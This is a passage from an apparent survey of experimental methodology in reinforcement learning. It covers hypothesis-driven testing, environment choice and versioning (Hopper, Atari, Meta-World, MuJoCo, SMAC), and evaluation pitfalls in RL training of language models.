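New methods can still be unstable on Baird's counterexample. The method introduced in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) oscillates there, which the paper's analysis traces to a conflict between the parts of the update that follow the behavior and target policies. But the details of the set-up matter. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) uses a version in which every action leads to the seventh state, and plain Q-learning stayed bounded over 1,500 steps in ten runs. Unless something restarts the agent, it stays in that state after its first move and rarely visits the six states that drive the divergence, so the result does not contradict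 Baird's.

### Two goals in four rooms

Jordan and colleagues illustrate scientific testing with an example about exploration. Their environment is a small grid of four connected rooms with two goals. One is ten steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and the other is seventeen steps away and gives a reward of 10. On one step in three, the agent moves as if it had chosen one of the other three actions. An agent that explores too little may find the near goal and settle for it.

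They started from Sarsa(λ) and added two ways of exploring. Intrinsic motivation adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has seldom tried. The bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and β sets the bonus's size. The other approach starts episodes in states the agent has reached before but rarely visited, so the agent still has to discover each state for itself. They also tested the two together, and ran each condition 100 times.

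Jordan and colleagues tested specific hypotheses, each with its own measurement, rather than ranking by return. They predicted that a larger β would make the agent spread its visits more evenly over states and actions, and tried six values from 0 to 5. The prediction held, though the effect faded as the bonuses shrank. At β = 5 the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonus had decayed, and when β was too small it tended to get trapped at the near goal. A good value of β therefore depends on the size of the rewards in the environment, which a researcher may not know in advance. A benchmark with one tuned value of β would not have shown this dependence.

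They also predicted that restarting would make agents spend more time in the room farthest from the start, and it did at every setting they tried. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the method deliberately puts the agent in places it has seldom been.

Their last question was whether exploration improves the policy everywhere or only in the states the agent usually passes through. For this they measured the distance

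$$\lVert v^{\pi} - v^{\star} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_s \big(v^{\pi}(s) - v^{\star}(s)\big)^2}$$

between the value of the agent's policy in each state and the best value that a policy with the same share of random moves could achieve. The restart methods improved the policy over more of the grid, about as much as starting every episode in a random state. But none of the methods came close to the best values. The return from the usual starting point says little about this, because it depends mainly on the states along the route. Jordan and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from a step size that never shrinks, but they left that for another experiment.

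All of this comes from one small grid with fixed settings. Starting an episode in a chosen state is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real robot. In a large environment, the agent would also have to estimate how familiar a state is, so a failure might come from the estimate rather than the idea. Jordan and colleagues suggest asking smaller questions in environments where a researcher has the resources for only one run. For example, the researcher could freeze a partly trained agent, switch its exploration method for a short time, measure the effect, and reset it.

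### When the best policy is known

Measuring how far an agent is from the optimal policy requires knowing that policy, which nobody does in most large environments. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) avoid this problem by generating a random neural network, defining it as the optimal policy, and rewarding the agent for choosing actions close to the network's. Researchers can then change one property of the task at a time and measure exactly how far each action falls short of the optimal one.

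Pleiss and colleagues compared three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, using ten seeds per configuration. TD3 did very well in simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the number of state and action variables grew. SAC handled that growth best, and PPO did best when rewards came only at long intervals. A single ranking would have hidden these differences. Pleiss and colleagues present the results as a check that their tasks work properly, and they did not test their explanations for the differences. Copying the hidden network always earns the most reward, so an agent never has to give up reward now to get more later. These environments therefore can't reveal a failure to plan.

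### The case for rankings

An idea that works in a small grid may fail elsewhere, and broad comparisons can catch this. Some count-based exploration bonuses, like the one in the four-rooms experiment, did well on a few Atari games but did worse than simple random exploration across the whole suite. No number of experiments in one grid would have exposed this problem.

An engineer with a robot to control has to choose a complete algorithm, and may not be able to wait until somebody understands why it works. Hooker agrees that benchmarks are right for developing finished products, but thinks research needs controlled experiments. He also warns that the standard problems are a biased sample. A problem usually enters the literature in a paper about an algorithm that solves it, so later algorithms with different strengths look weak on the accepted set. An engineer whose problem differs from those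 in the set may therefore choose badly by relying on a ranking.

Jordan and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but use them for a more limited purpose. A researcher would first use scientific tests to learn how an idea works, then run benchmarks as "sanity or scaling checks" to see whether it still works outside a controlled setting. Because these checks support weaker claims, they can be less strict than a ranking, which needs a great many seeds to be reliable. Jordan and colleagues also want researchers to report where the algorithm fails.

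This is a good answer to the worry about toy problems, but it helps the engineer less, since checking that a method still works does not show which of two methods to use. Patterson and colleagues have a better suggestion for that choice. They think large comparisons are worth doing as separate studies, and that a paper introducing a new algorithm need not include one. Castro adds that carefully designed experiments in classic control or miniature Atari can yield insights that carry over to the full Atari suite. He cites his own earlier work for this, so evidence from people with less of a stake in the answer would be useful.

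### Writing the hypothesis down first

Patterson and colleagues warn against HARKing, short for "hypothesis after results known". A researcher runs an experiment without a prediction, then looks for a performance measure on which the new algorithm comes out ahead. If there isn't one, the researcher tries other environments until there is, and then writes the paper as though that comparison had been planned from the start. Patterson and colleagues list this among common errors but don't say how common it is.

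Suppose two algorithms are equally good, but chance gives the new one a convincing-looking win in 5% of comparisons. After ten independent comparisons, the probability of at least one such win is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Readers who see only the winning comparison cannot know about the other nine.

A hypothesis written before the runs limits this freedom because it fixes what to measure. Patterson and colleagues give the example of predicting that a new algorithm will need fewer steps to reach its first positive reward. For the altered Expected Sarsa, that would mean counting the steps to the first goal. If the count did not fall, the prediction would have failed even if the final return improved. Hooker similarly advises researchers to measure only what the explanation predicts. In his example, that is the size of the search and not the running time, which also depends on the machine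 and the programmer's skill.

A written prediction also makes surprises easier to notice. The effect of target networks in Baird's example stood out because researchers expected the estimates to diverge. Researchers can still explore their data after the planned test, and many good ideas start that way. But an explanation they think of then, like Jordan and colleagues' guess about the step size, is a new hypothesis and needs new runs to test it.

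## Choosing environments, and when to build a new one

The researcher who altered Expected Sarsa has written down a claim, for instance that the new version needs fewer steps to reach its first goal, and must now choose where to test it. Patterson and colleagues recommend starting with a diagnostic environment that isolates the claimed property, then moving to established benchmarks. The researcher should add further environments only for a reason they can state.

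### A reason for each environment

A diagnostic environment should exaggerate the problem that the new method is supposed to solve, so that the effect is large enough to see. A suitable one often already exists. For example, a researcher who suspects that an algorithm settles on poor policies because it explores too little can use Riverswim, which was designed to test that. Methods with theoretical guarantees still need this kind of test. Emphatic TD, a variant of temporal-difference learning, should in theory converge on Baird's seven-state counterexample, but its estimates vary so widely that in practice it converges very poorly and needs careful tuning.

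The benchmark that follows only has to show whether something is obviously broken, so it should be one where researchers already know the baseline does well. Mountain Car suits the altered Expected Sarsa because its close relative Sarsa(λ) learns quickly there. If the altered version learns far more slowly, the researcher has reason to look for a fault. Beating the baseline in an environment where it barely learns would mean little.

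Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to ask why they are adding another environment and to choose it deliberately. A good reason might be that the claim covers tasks with rare rewards, but every environment so far gives a reward at each step. They also expect a new algorithm to do worse than existing ones in some environments, and want researchers to report those results along with the wins.

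Adding environments doesn't always strengthen the evidence, partly because it leaves fewer runs for each one. With a budget of 300 runs, a researcher can run each of two algorithms 30 times in five environments or five times in thirty. Patterson and colleagues consider an average over three or five runs risky in most cases, so the wider experiment may produce thirty unreliable comparisons instead of five sound ones. Runs are independent draws from one distribution, whereas a suite contains whatever its designers chose to include. An algorithm that wins in 24 of 30 environments therefore doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of winning in the next one. Each added environment also gives an algorithm another chance to win by luck.

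A collection is still useful if the researcher treats it as one large environment. Patterson and colleagues suggest grouping the classic control tasks Mountain Car, Cartpole and Acrobot into a single set and reporting performance across it. A few runs in each add up to many in total. The result supports a claim about the set as a whole, but is much weaker evidence about any one environment.

Some researchers don't have the compute for enough runs in a demanding environment such as Atari. Patterson and colleagues compare them to a lab that can pay for only one rat, and argue that such a lab should do different research rather than run the study with one rat. For the altered Expected Sarsa, a complete experiment in a small maze is better than an incomplete one on Atari.

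### The Hopper study

A single environment that stands in for a whole class can also mislead. Voelcker and Hussing demonstrated this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Both main suites of MuJoCo tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, include a version. Voelcker and Hussing start from the requirement that an algorithm that does well in one environment should also do well in others with similar objectives, which most benchmark users take for granted. Algorithms should meet this requirement easily on the two versions of Hopper, which have the same robot and goal.

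The Gym robot has four body parts and three joints, while the Control Suite robot has five body parts and four joints. In Gym, the robot gets a bonus at each step for staying roughly upright and another for moving forward, with a small penalty for using a lot of force. The episode ends if it topples. In the Control Suite, as in that suite's other tasks, rewards are between 0 and 1 and episodes last 1,000 steps, even after a fall. An agent that can't get up gets no reward for the remaining steps, so rewards are rarer in practice.

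Voelcker and Hussing chose four algorithms whose inventors had tested them on the Gym version. SAC learns directly from experience. Model-based Policy Optimization (MBPO) and Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learn a model of how the environment responds and use it to train the policy. Diversity is All You Need (DIAYN) ignores the reward and tries to learn a set of skills that a classifier can tell apart. Voelcker and Hussing kept each algorithm's published hyperparameters and ran all but DIAYN with 30 seeds on the Gym version, the Control Suite version, and a modified Gym version in which falling over does not end the episode.

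On the standard Gym version, SAC solved the task, and the two model-based methods matched or beat it. On the Control Suite version, SAC did poorly and both model-based methods earned no reward. A researcher who had used only Gym would have concluded that learning a model helps, or at least does no harm, while one who had used only the Control Suite would have concluded that it hurts.

The study included the modified Gym version to test whether early termination was the cause. Without termination, MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so termination cannot explain why ALM earned nothing on the Control Suite. The extra joint, the bounded reward and the different observations remain possible causes, and the study did not vary them one at a time.

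The DIAYN result concerns what the agent learns rather than its score. On the Gym version, the original paper reported a variety of skills that involved movement. On the Control Suite version, nearly every skill was a pose that the robot reached in the first 50 to 100 steps and then held. If falling over has no consequences, holding different poses is an easy way to make skills distinguishable. Voelcker and Hussing plausibly attribute the change to the missing termination, but they did not test this by running DIAYN on the modified Gym version.

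The study shows that the published algorithms, run as downloaded, rank differently on two tasks that most papers would describe with the same words. It does not show that model-based learning fails on this robot. TD-MPC2, which is also model-based, performs strongly on the Control Suite version, but Voelcker and Hussing left it out because adapting it to Gym's early termination might have taken substantial changes to its code. All four algorithms also had hyperparameters chosen for Gym. Voelcker and Hussing report that moderate tuning did not fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM, but a thorough search might have.

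An engineer with one particular robot can ignore much of this, because the simulator only has to resemble that robot. A researcher who uses Hopper as a sample of "legged locomotion" has to account for it, either by running both versions to support a claim about locomotion or by naming the version used and narrowing the claim.

### How the choice of games changes a ranking

The same thing happens when researchers choose a subset from a larger suite. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games. He ran each algorithm five times per game, rescaled the scores against a human player's, and summarised each subset by its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. The ranking of the two algorithms could change dramatically with the subset. With only five runs per game, chance may account for some of these changes, but the finding agrees with a much larger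 comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, in which rankings on single games often disagreed with the ranking on the whole suite.

Researchers use subsets because running the full suite takes a lot of compute. In 2023, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter tried to make the choice of games less arbitrary. By Castro's account, they used a statistical method to find a set of five games, called Atari-5, and a set of ten, on which algorithms rank in nearly the same order as on the full suite. This is better than picking games by taste, and Castro used Atari-5 for some of his experiments. But its usefulness depends on new algorithms behaving like the ones in the original data. A method with an unusual strength, such as long-term memory, could do well on the games that the subset leaves out. Castro also objects that Atari-5 is designed to predict one summary score, while he wants researchers to study individual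 games.

Castro's advice to analyse results game by game is hard to follow on a limited computing budget. Five runs on each of 60 games give 300 runs for estimating performance across the suite, but only five for estimating performance on Pong. A researcher who follows the advice needs either more runs per game or a smaller set of games chosen for a reason.

A good reason for choosing certain environments does not justify conclusions about others. The exploration research that Taïga and colleagues re-examined in 2020 had a good reason to focus on Atari games with very rare rewards, but its conclusions did not hold for the whole suite. The experiments should have included games with frequent rewards from the beginning, because a novelty bonus can draw an agent away from rewards it has already found, as the largest bonus did in the four-rooms grid.

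### Tuning on some environments, testing on others

Subset choice matters even more when researchers tune on the environments they report. Castro recommends that researchers name two non-overlapping sets of environments in every paper, one for tuning and one for evaluation, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set, much as Bellemare and colleagues did in 2012. The researcher fixes both sets first, tunes the new method and every baseline on the tuning set, freezes all hyperparameters, and only then runs anything on the evaluation set. Adjusting a setting after seeing the evaluation scores turns the evaluation set into a second tuning set.

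Mountain Car on its own cannot be split into separate environments for tuning and testing. To solve this, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed sampling environments from a distribution. They had earlier suggested building environments with adjustable parameters, such as the gravity in Mountain Car. A researcher could draw some values of gravity for tuning and new ones for testing. An agent whose settings happen to suit one hill and one gravity would then lose its advantage.

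Whiteson and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the maze agent's overlapping grids that adapts to the range of the observations. In a single environment, a researcher can find a good grid by trial and error, so adapting the grid helps little. It should help more when the range differs between environments, and their initial results supported this.

Many newer suites sample their environments from a distribution. Taboga and colleagues generate simulated buildings by sampling properties such as size, insulation, air leakage and window-to-wall ratio within realistic limits for the local climate, and set some of the buildings aside for testing. The choice of distribution can still favour a method as much as the choice of a single environment can. Testing on buildings from the same generator also doesn't show how an agent copes with something the generator never produces.

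Pleiss and colleagues measure that second kind of generalisation separately. In their synthetic tasks, the state always stays inside a box during training, and they know the optimal policy everywhere, so they can test an agent on states outside the box. On average across their experiments, performance fell by 1.4% just outside the box and by 5.1% in the most distant region they tried. Agents that did better inside tended to lose more outside, with a correlation of 0.66, so performance on familiar states was a poor guide to how well an agent would perform on unfamiliar ones.

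### Choosing tasks for language models

Reinforcement learning research on language models relies heavily on Qwen models trained on mathematics problems. Separate studies in that setting found, surprisingly, that training on a single example could match training on a whole dataset, that random rewards could improve a model, and that learning only from wrong answers worked about as well as learning from all of them. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on both mathematics and logic puzzles.

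They suspected that what matters is how well the model can already do the task, and measured this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

With eight attempts, two of them correct, and $k = 4$, pass@k is $1 - 15/70$, or about 0.79. A model that usually fails on the first try can thus have a high pass@k, because it can solve the problem, but not reliably.

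The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. "One example" is a problem chosen with the original work's selection method.

| Model and test | Before training | Full training | Random rewards | One example | Only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
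| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training with correct rewards helped in every row. All the shortcuts worked for Qwen on mathematics, but they mostly failed elsewhere. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, neither a single example nor training on wrong answers alone helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts bring out abilities a model already has and cannot teach it an unfamiliar task.

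Random rewards can raise a model's score even when it has not seen the test problems before, although another group had proposed prior exposure as a simpler explanation for Qwen's gains. There is some evidence that Qwen had seen MATH500. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, against 4% for Llama. But Wu and colleagues also used a set of puzzles called Operation, where neither model could complete a single problem in this way. Both models had a high pass@k on these puzzles, and random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 53.6 and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2.

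The pattern has exceptions. Llama counts as weak at mathematics in this study, yet learning only from wrong answers gave it most of the gain from full training. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by nearly nine points. The two models also differ in more than family, since this Llama had already been trained to follow instructions and this Qwen had not. Even so, the study gives good reason to measure pass@k before training and to include at least one task where the model does badly and at least one other model family, because a method tested only on Qwen and mathematics may not work elsewhere.

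Researchers must also decide how the test problems should differ from the training problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain if it could train on the test itself. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems, then scored both on the test problems. Their Oracle Performance Gap is the difference as a share of the second copy's score:

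$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{trained on test}} - P_{\text{trained on train}}}{P_{\text{trained on test}}} .$$

With reinforcement learning, models scored almost the same whether they trained on the training problems or the test problems. The gap ranged from −0.77% to 1.07% across four benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen. On MATH, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.80 before training, 74.04 after training on the training problems and 74.00 after training on the test problems. The gap was also small with a Llama model, another training algorithm and other subjects. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate written solutions, the gap ranged from 4.66% to 36.04%.

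Chen and colleagues infer that these benchmarks no longer distinguish real generalisation from pattern matching. The gap alone cannot show that, because a method that generalised perfectly to new problems of the same kind would also have a gap of zero. The comparison with supervised training is weak too. On MATH, the larger model scored only 64.20 after supervised training on the test problems, lower than with no training, so the gap compares two models that training had made worse. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, the scores after supervised training on the test problems match the untrained models' scores to two decimal places at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

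Their other tests are more relevant to choosing tasks. They trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. Compared with the untrained model, the larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The smaller model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. With 80 problems, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, so the decline across the sets is better evidence than the loss on the farthest set.

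They also changed a rule in some of the mathematics problems, such as the order of operations, and told the model to follow the new rule. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness. But it shows that a held-out set drawn from the same source as the training data can miss a serious failure.

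### Checking an environment with trivial policies

Before trusting an environment, a researcher should find out how well an agent can score without doing what the environment is meant to test. At Atari Tennis, for example, a policy of doing nothing beat every learning agent. Patterson and colleagues ask for comparisons with "stupid baselines", such as a random policy, even when earlier papers left them out.

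Many multi-agent papers use the StarCraft II combat scenarios known as SMAC. Each agent controls one unit, and the scenarios are meant to test whether agents can coordinate when each one sees only part of the battlefield. *SMACv2* (2022) tested whether the agents need to see the battlefield at all. It trained two standard algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, first normally and then with all observations removed, so that each agent knew only its own identity number and the time step. Such an agent has an open-loop policy, which amounts to a memorised sequence of moves.

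Overall, the open-loop policies did significantly worse, but in the easy scenarios they matched the normal policies, and in some scenarios labelled hard or very hard they came close or at least won a fair share of battles. Battles in SMAC are so predictable that a memorised plan can win. A good score in those scenarios is therefore not evidence that agents have learned to act on incomplete information. In the maze from the first section, the noise in each move would gradually push an agent with a memorised route off course. The Atari console is also deterministic, and researchers later added random repetition of actions partly to defeat memorised play.

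Designers can also set the reward so that a trivial agent scores zero, though they should still run such an agent to check. In the tasks of Pleiss and colleagues, every action is a number between 0 and 1, and the basic reward is 1 minus the average distance from the optimal action. An agent that always chooses 0.5 would average 0.75 without learning anything. The researchers therefore subtract 0.75, multiply by 4, and set negative results to zero, and they state that the constant agent then earns a return of 0.

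The constant agent earns more than that, because rewards on bad steps are set to zero and so don't offset the rewards on good steps. Suppose there is one action and the optimal value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time the optimal value lies within 0.25 of the agent's choice, and the average reward on those steps is 0.5, so the constant agent earns a quarter of the maximum. With four independent actions, as in the default task, it earns about 12 points out of 100. This is a small flaw in a careful design, and running the constant agent once would have revealed it.

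### What a new environment costs

Patterson and colleagues are wary of new environments because most researchers learn a lot about designing algorithms but little about designing environments, so a new one may well be faulty. Published environments may be faulty too. Even Mountain Car took its familiar form only after other researchers had changed the original's hill, actions and rewards.

Most of the work in adopting a new environment is retuning the baselines. Three baselines, with 20 settings each and five runs per setting, require 300 runs before the actual comparison starts. If the researcher tunes only the new method, a win in the new environment is nearly meaningless.

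Changing an existing environment brings the same obligation, because it makes the old scores invalid. Examples are Gym's shorter time limit for Mountain Car and the two sets of rewards in Meta-World. Changes can also shape the task to suit the method. In a hypothetical example from Patterson and colleagues, a researcher finds that DQN does surprisingly badly on Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright. The researcher makes exploration easier by cutting episodes short and starting them from random positions, and DQN then learns. Later, DQN beats a quite different kind of algorithm in the modified environment. The researcher did not intend to favour DQN, but made every change in response to its weaknesses.

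Patterson and colleagues exempt diagnostic environments from most of this. Researchers often introduce a tiny environment to make a conceptual point, and no one uses it again. Such an environment is also designed to suit the new method, but the researcher claims only that the agent can do something specific, such as remember a button, not that it is better in general.

A new benchmark needs a stronger justification, usually a question that researchers can't study in any existing environment. Taboga and colleagues justify theirs well. Existing benchmarks for generalisation mostly vary things like friction or the position of a target, while the agent's controls stay the same. Existing platforms for controlling buildings offer a few dozen models between them. In the new suite, an agent can train to manage only airflow, using five controls, and then move to the same kind of building where it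 also manages air temperature, using ten. Taboga and colleagues also point out that researchers in this area already build their own test environments, often around one method, and that others find these hard to reproduce. In such a field, a shared new environment can reduce the tailoring of environments to methods.

### Extending an old suite or starting afresh

Castro's reasons for keeping Atari match the four criteria he proposes for any benchmark: it should be well understood, diverse, free of experimenter bias and easy to extend. He favours extending an old suite over building a new one because designers can easily introduce their assumptions into a suite meant to evaluate one ability.

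The criteria omit the property that matters most in the Hopper study, which is whether success in the benchmark predicts success elsewhere. Both Hoppers are familiar and belong to varied suites, yet success in one doesn't predict success in the other. Voelcker and Hussing want researchers to replace labels such as "legged robot" with quantities they can measure in any environment, and to test whether environments with similar values produce similar results. They cite one promising example, a measure of how hard it is to explore each Atari game. Until more such measures exist, researchers can't say with much confidence which problems a benchmark represents.

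Researchers have tried to repair SMAC both by building new scenarios and by modifying the original maps. The new benchmark SMACv2 randomises the units' types and starting positions and restricts what the agents can see, so a memorised plan should no longer work, but it drops the original maps. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) presents MessySMAC, which also adds noise to the observations but keeps the original maps. With MessySMAC, a researcher can increase the randomness on a familiar map and see how much of its old score an algorithm keeps. With SMACv2, every algorithm needs a new baseline score, and any difference from the old one could come from either the randomness or the new scenarios.

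An extension like MessySMAC is the better choice when researchers can add the missing property as an option to switch on and off. The analogue-joystick version of Atari is a similar extension. It runs on the same emulator as the original, so researchers can directly compare agents with continuous and discrete controls. But an extension keeps the old suite's other flaws, and no option added to Atari will make it test whether an agent can cope with a different set of controls in every building. Testing that requires building a new environment and retuning the baselines.

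## Matching versions, settings and training length to the earlier work

Suppose the researcher who altered Expected Sarsa tests it in an existing environment, Mountain Car, where older papers offer plenty of scores for comparison. The task behind those scores has changed at least twice. Andrew Moore introduced it in his 1990 doctoral thesis as Puck on a Hill, with continuous actions and a reward for reaching the goal. Years later Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, changed the hill to a cosine wave and gave the agent discrete actions and a reward of -1 per step. Patterson and colleagues report that this version was the standard for over 20 years, until OpenAI Gym introduced its 200-step limit. The same agent can look good on the Gym version and poor on Sutton and Barto's.

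The researcher has to find out which environment version, settings and training length an older paper used. Papers often leave some of this out, and a mismatch can change the results by more than the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### Two sets of rewards under one name

Meta-World, a suite of 50 robot-arm tasks, is the best-documented case of a benchmark changing between versions. Its first reward functions, V1, were adapted from a reward for picking up an object and placing it, with parts changed or removed for the other tasks. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward at each step started slightly below zero and reached about 1,200 on success. The second set, V2, gives rewards from roughly 0 to 10 in every task, because earlier research had found that an agent struggles to learn several tasks at once when their rewards differ greatly in size. According to McLean and colleagues,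 V2 overwrote V1 at some point, and later papers compared scores from the two versions.

This was easy to miss because papers report success rates, which range from 0 to 100 under either set of rewards. If they had reported returns, a hundredfold drop would have been obvious.

McLean and colleagues reimplemented several methods and trained each under both sets, using ten seeds and the hyperparameters from that method's original paper. Three of the methods are network designs that help one agent share what it learns across tasks: Soft Modularization (2020), PaCo (2022) and MOORE (2024). The table gives their success rates on MT10, a benchmark of ten tasks. The published figures all come from the paper introducing MOORE, which listed them side by side.

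| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization's published score came from V1, and the other two scores came from V2. In the published figures, MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 16.9 points, but it trails by 1.7 points when both train on V2 and by 10 when both train on V1. On the larger set, MT50, MOORE's published lead is 11.9 points, but it trails by 0.5 when both train on V2.

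A 1.7-point difference over ten seeds is too small to show that Soft Modularization is better than MOORE. The rerun also has a weakness, since the reimplemented MOORE scored 5.5 points below the originally reported 88.7. But even if 88.7 is right, MOORE would lead Soft Modularization's V2 score of 84.9 by only 3.8 points, so most of MOORE's published advantage came from the rewards and not from the method.

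PaCo's collapse under V1 is harder to interpret. McLean and colleagues took each method's hyperparameters from its own paper, so PaCo ran on V1 with settings chosen for V2, which may explain some of the drop. The same kind of mismatch should have hurt Soft Modularization on V2, yet its score rose by 13.5 points.

The effect of the reward version depends on the algorithm, so adding a fixed correction can't repair the old comparisons. McLean and colleagues also tested two methods that learn to adapt to new tasks. MAML did about equally well under both sets of rewards, but RL² did much worse under V1, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input.

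Published numbers for the same method can also disagree. McLean and colleagues list PaCo's published MT10 score as 85.4 in one table and 71.6 in another, without explaining the difference. Their own rerun gave 73.6, close to the second figure. For PCGrad, a fourth method, the published score was 90 and their rerun gave 70.5. They suspect that PCGrad's inventors used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists, in which case no one can check the original score.

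The new release of Meta-World lets users choose either the V1 or V2 rewards. This is better than adding a third set, because researchers can now match whichever set an older paper used.

### Version numbers that change the score

The MuJoCo locomotion tasks have had version numbers from the start, as in Hopper-v4. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, describes their history in its announcement *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. Version 1 corrected configuration errors in the 2016 originals. Version 2 used a newer interface to the simulator, and version 3 let users modify the reward and, to a small extent, the robot. Version 4 moved the tasks to the official Python module that Google DeepMind released after buying MuJoCo, but removed the options added in version 3.

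Version 5 brought the options back and fixed several faults that affect scores. Some tasks give the robot a bonus for each "healthy" step, roughly one where it has not fallen, but the old code also gave the bonus for unhealthy steps. A penalty for contact forces was always zero, and one robot's right foot had a friction of 0.9, against 1.9 for its left. The foundation reports that agents learn faster with the corrected bonus. A researcher who trains a new method on version 5 and copies a baseline's score from version 4 may therefore see a gain that comes from the bug fix.

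Gymnasium still includes versions 2 to 4 so that researchers can reproduce older results, but it has dropped version 1 and earlier. Even the same version of a task may behave slightly differently from one release of the MuJoCo simulator to the next. According to the Farama Foundation, this is because the order of the simulator's floating-point operations changes, which affects rounding. Rounding differences can grow over a long episode, so a careful paper gives the simulator's version along with the task's.

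### The settings behind an Atari score

The Atari games have not changed since they were sold for the console, but the software around them varies. An emulator, Stella, runs the game. The Arcade Learning Environment sends the agent's actions to Stella and returns the screen and score, and most researchers add another library on top. Each layer has settings, and changing these settings shifted DQN's scores in Castro's experiments.

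Frame skip is the number of frames for which the emulator repeats each action. Early work on the Arcade Learning Environment used 5, but the DQN team used 4, which is now the usual value. After each skip, the agent sees a combination of the last two frames, because some games draw certain objects only on every other frame. Frame skip also changes how many decisions an agent makes in the same number of frames. In 200 million frames, it makes 50 million decisions at a skip of 4 and 40 million at a skip of 5. If a paper reports training length in "steps" without specifying frames or decisions, a reader's estimate of that length can be off by a factor of four or five.

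Frame stacking gives the agent several recent observations at once, usually four, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. With a frame skip of 4, the stack covers about a quarter of a second of play. Castro varied frame skip and frame stacking for DQN on the five Atari-5 games, with five seeds each, and both had a large effect on performance.

The action set is either all 18 joystick inputs or only those that have distinct effects in the game. In Phoenix, for example, the reduced set has 8 actions, since pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same result. Most libraries use the reduced set by default. An agent with the full set has to learn that many of its actions are equivalent, so it faces a somewhat different problem.

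Researchers added sticky actions to Atari, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so that agents could not score well just by memorising moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* showed how well memorising can work without them by testing the Brute, an algorithm that records every sequence of moves it has tried and mostly replays the best one, with occasional random changes. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN.

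With sticky actions, on each frame the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the agent's new one. This is a mild disturbance, since at a frame skip of 4 an agent's choice is skipped entirely only once in $4^4 = 256$ times. Yet the Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. The third algorithm, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed descriptions of the screen, lost 18% of its score on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. Those losses are small beside the Brute's, but as large as many of the gains that papers report. Scores with sticky actions should therefore not be compared with scores without them, even if neither method memorises.

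Before sticky actions, researchers tried other ways to make games less deterministic, so older scores come from several different set-ups. The DQN team started each game with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30. This has no effect in Freeway, and games are still deterministic after the random start. Another group started agents at positions sampled from a human's game, but an agent that starts late in a game of Pong can't score the full 21 points. OpenAI Gym randomised how many frames each action lasted.

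Another setting is whether an episode ends when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. The DQN team ended training episodes at each lost life but tested agents on whole games. Ending episodes this way teaches the agent to expect no reward after losing a life, so it has a strong reason to stay alive. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, because the life counter is game-specific information and later work found that using it can hurt performance.

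Castro reports that losing a life does not end the episode by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, but does in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. A researcher who runs a new method in CleanRL and a baseline in Dopamine, both with default settings, is therefore training them on different tasks. If the code records the return of each training episode, the CleanRL figure could cover a single life and the Dopamine figure a whole game.

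The table compares the protocol in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with the defaults that Castro lists.

| Setting | *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* | Defaults in Castro's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 |
| Frames stacked | 4 for DQN | 4 |
| Actions | all 18 | reduced set for each game |
| Chance of repeating the previous action | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Losing a life ends the episode | no | depends on the library |
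| Longest episode | 18,000 frames (5 minutes) | 108,000 frames (30 minutes) |

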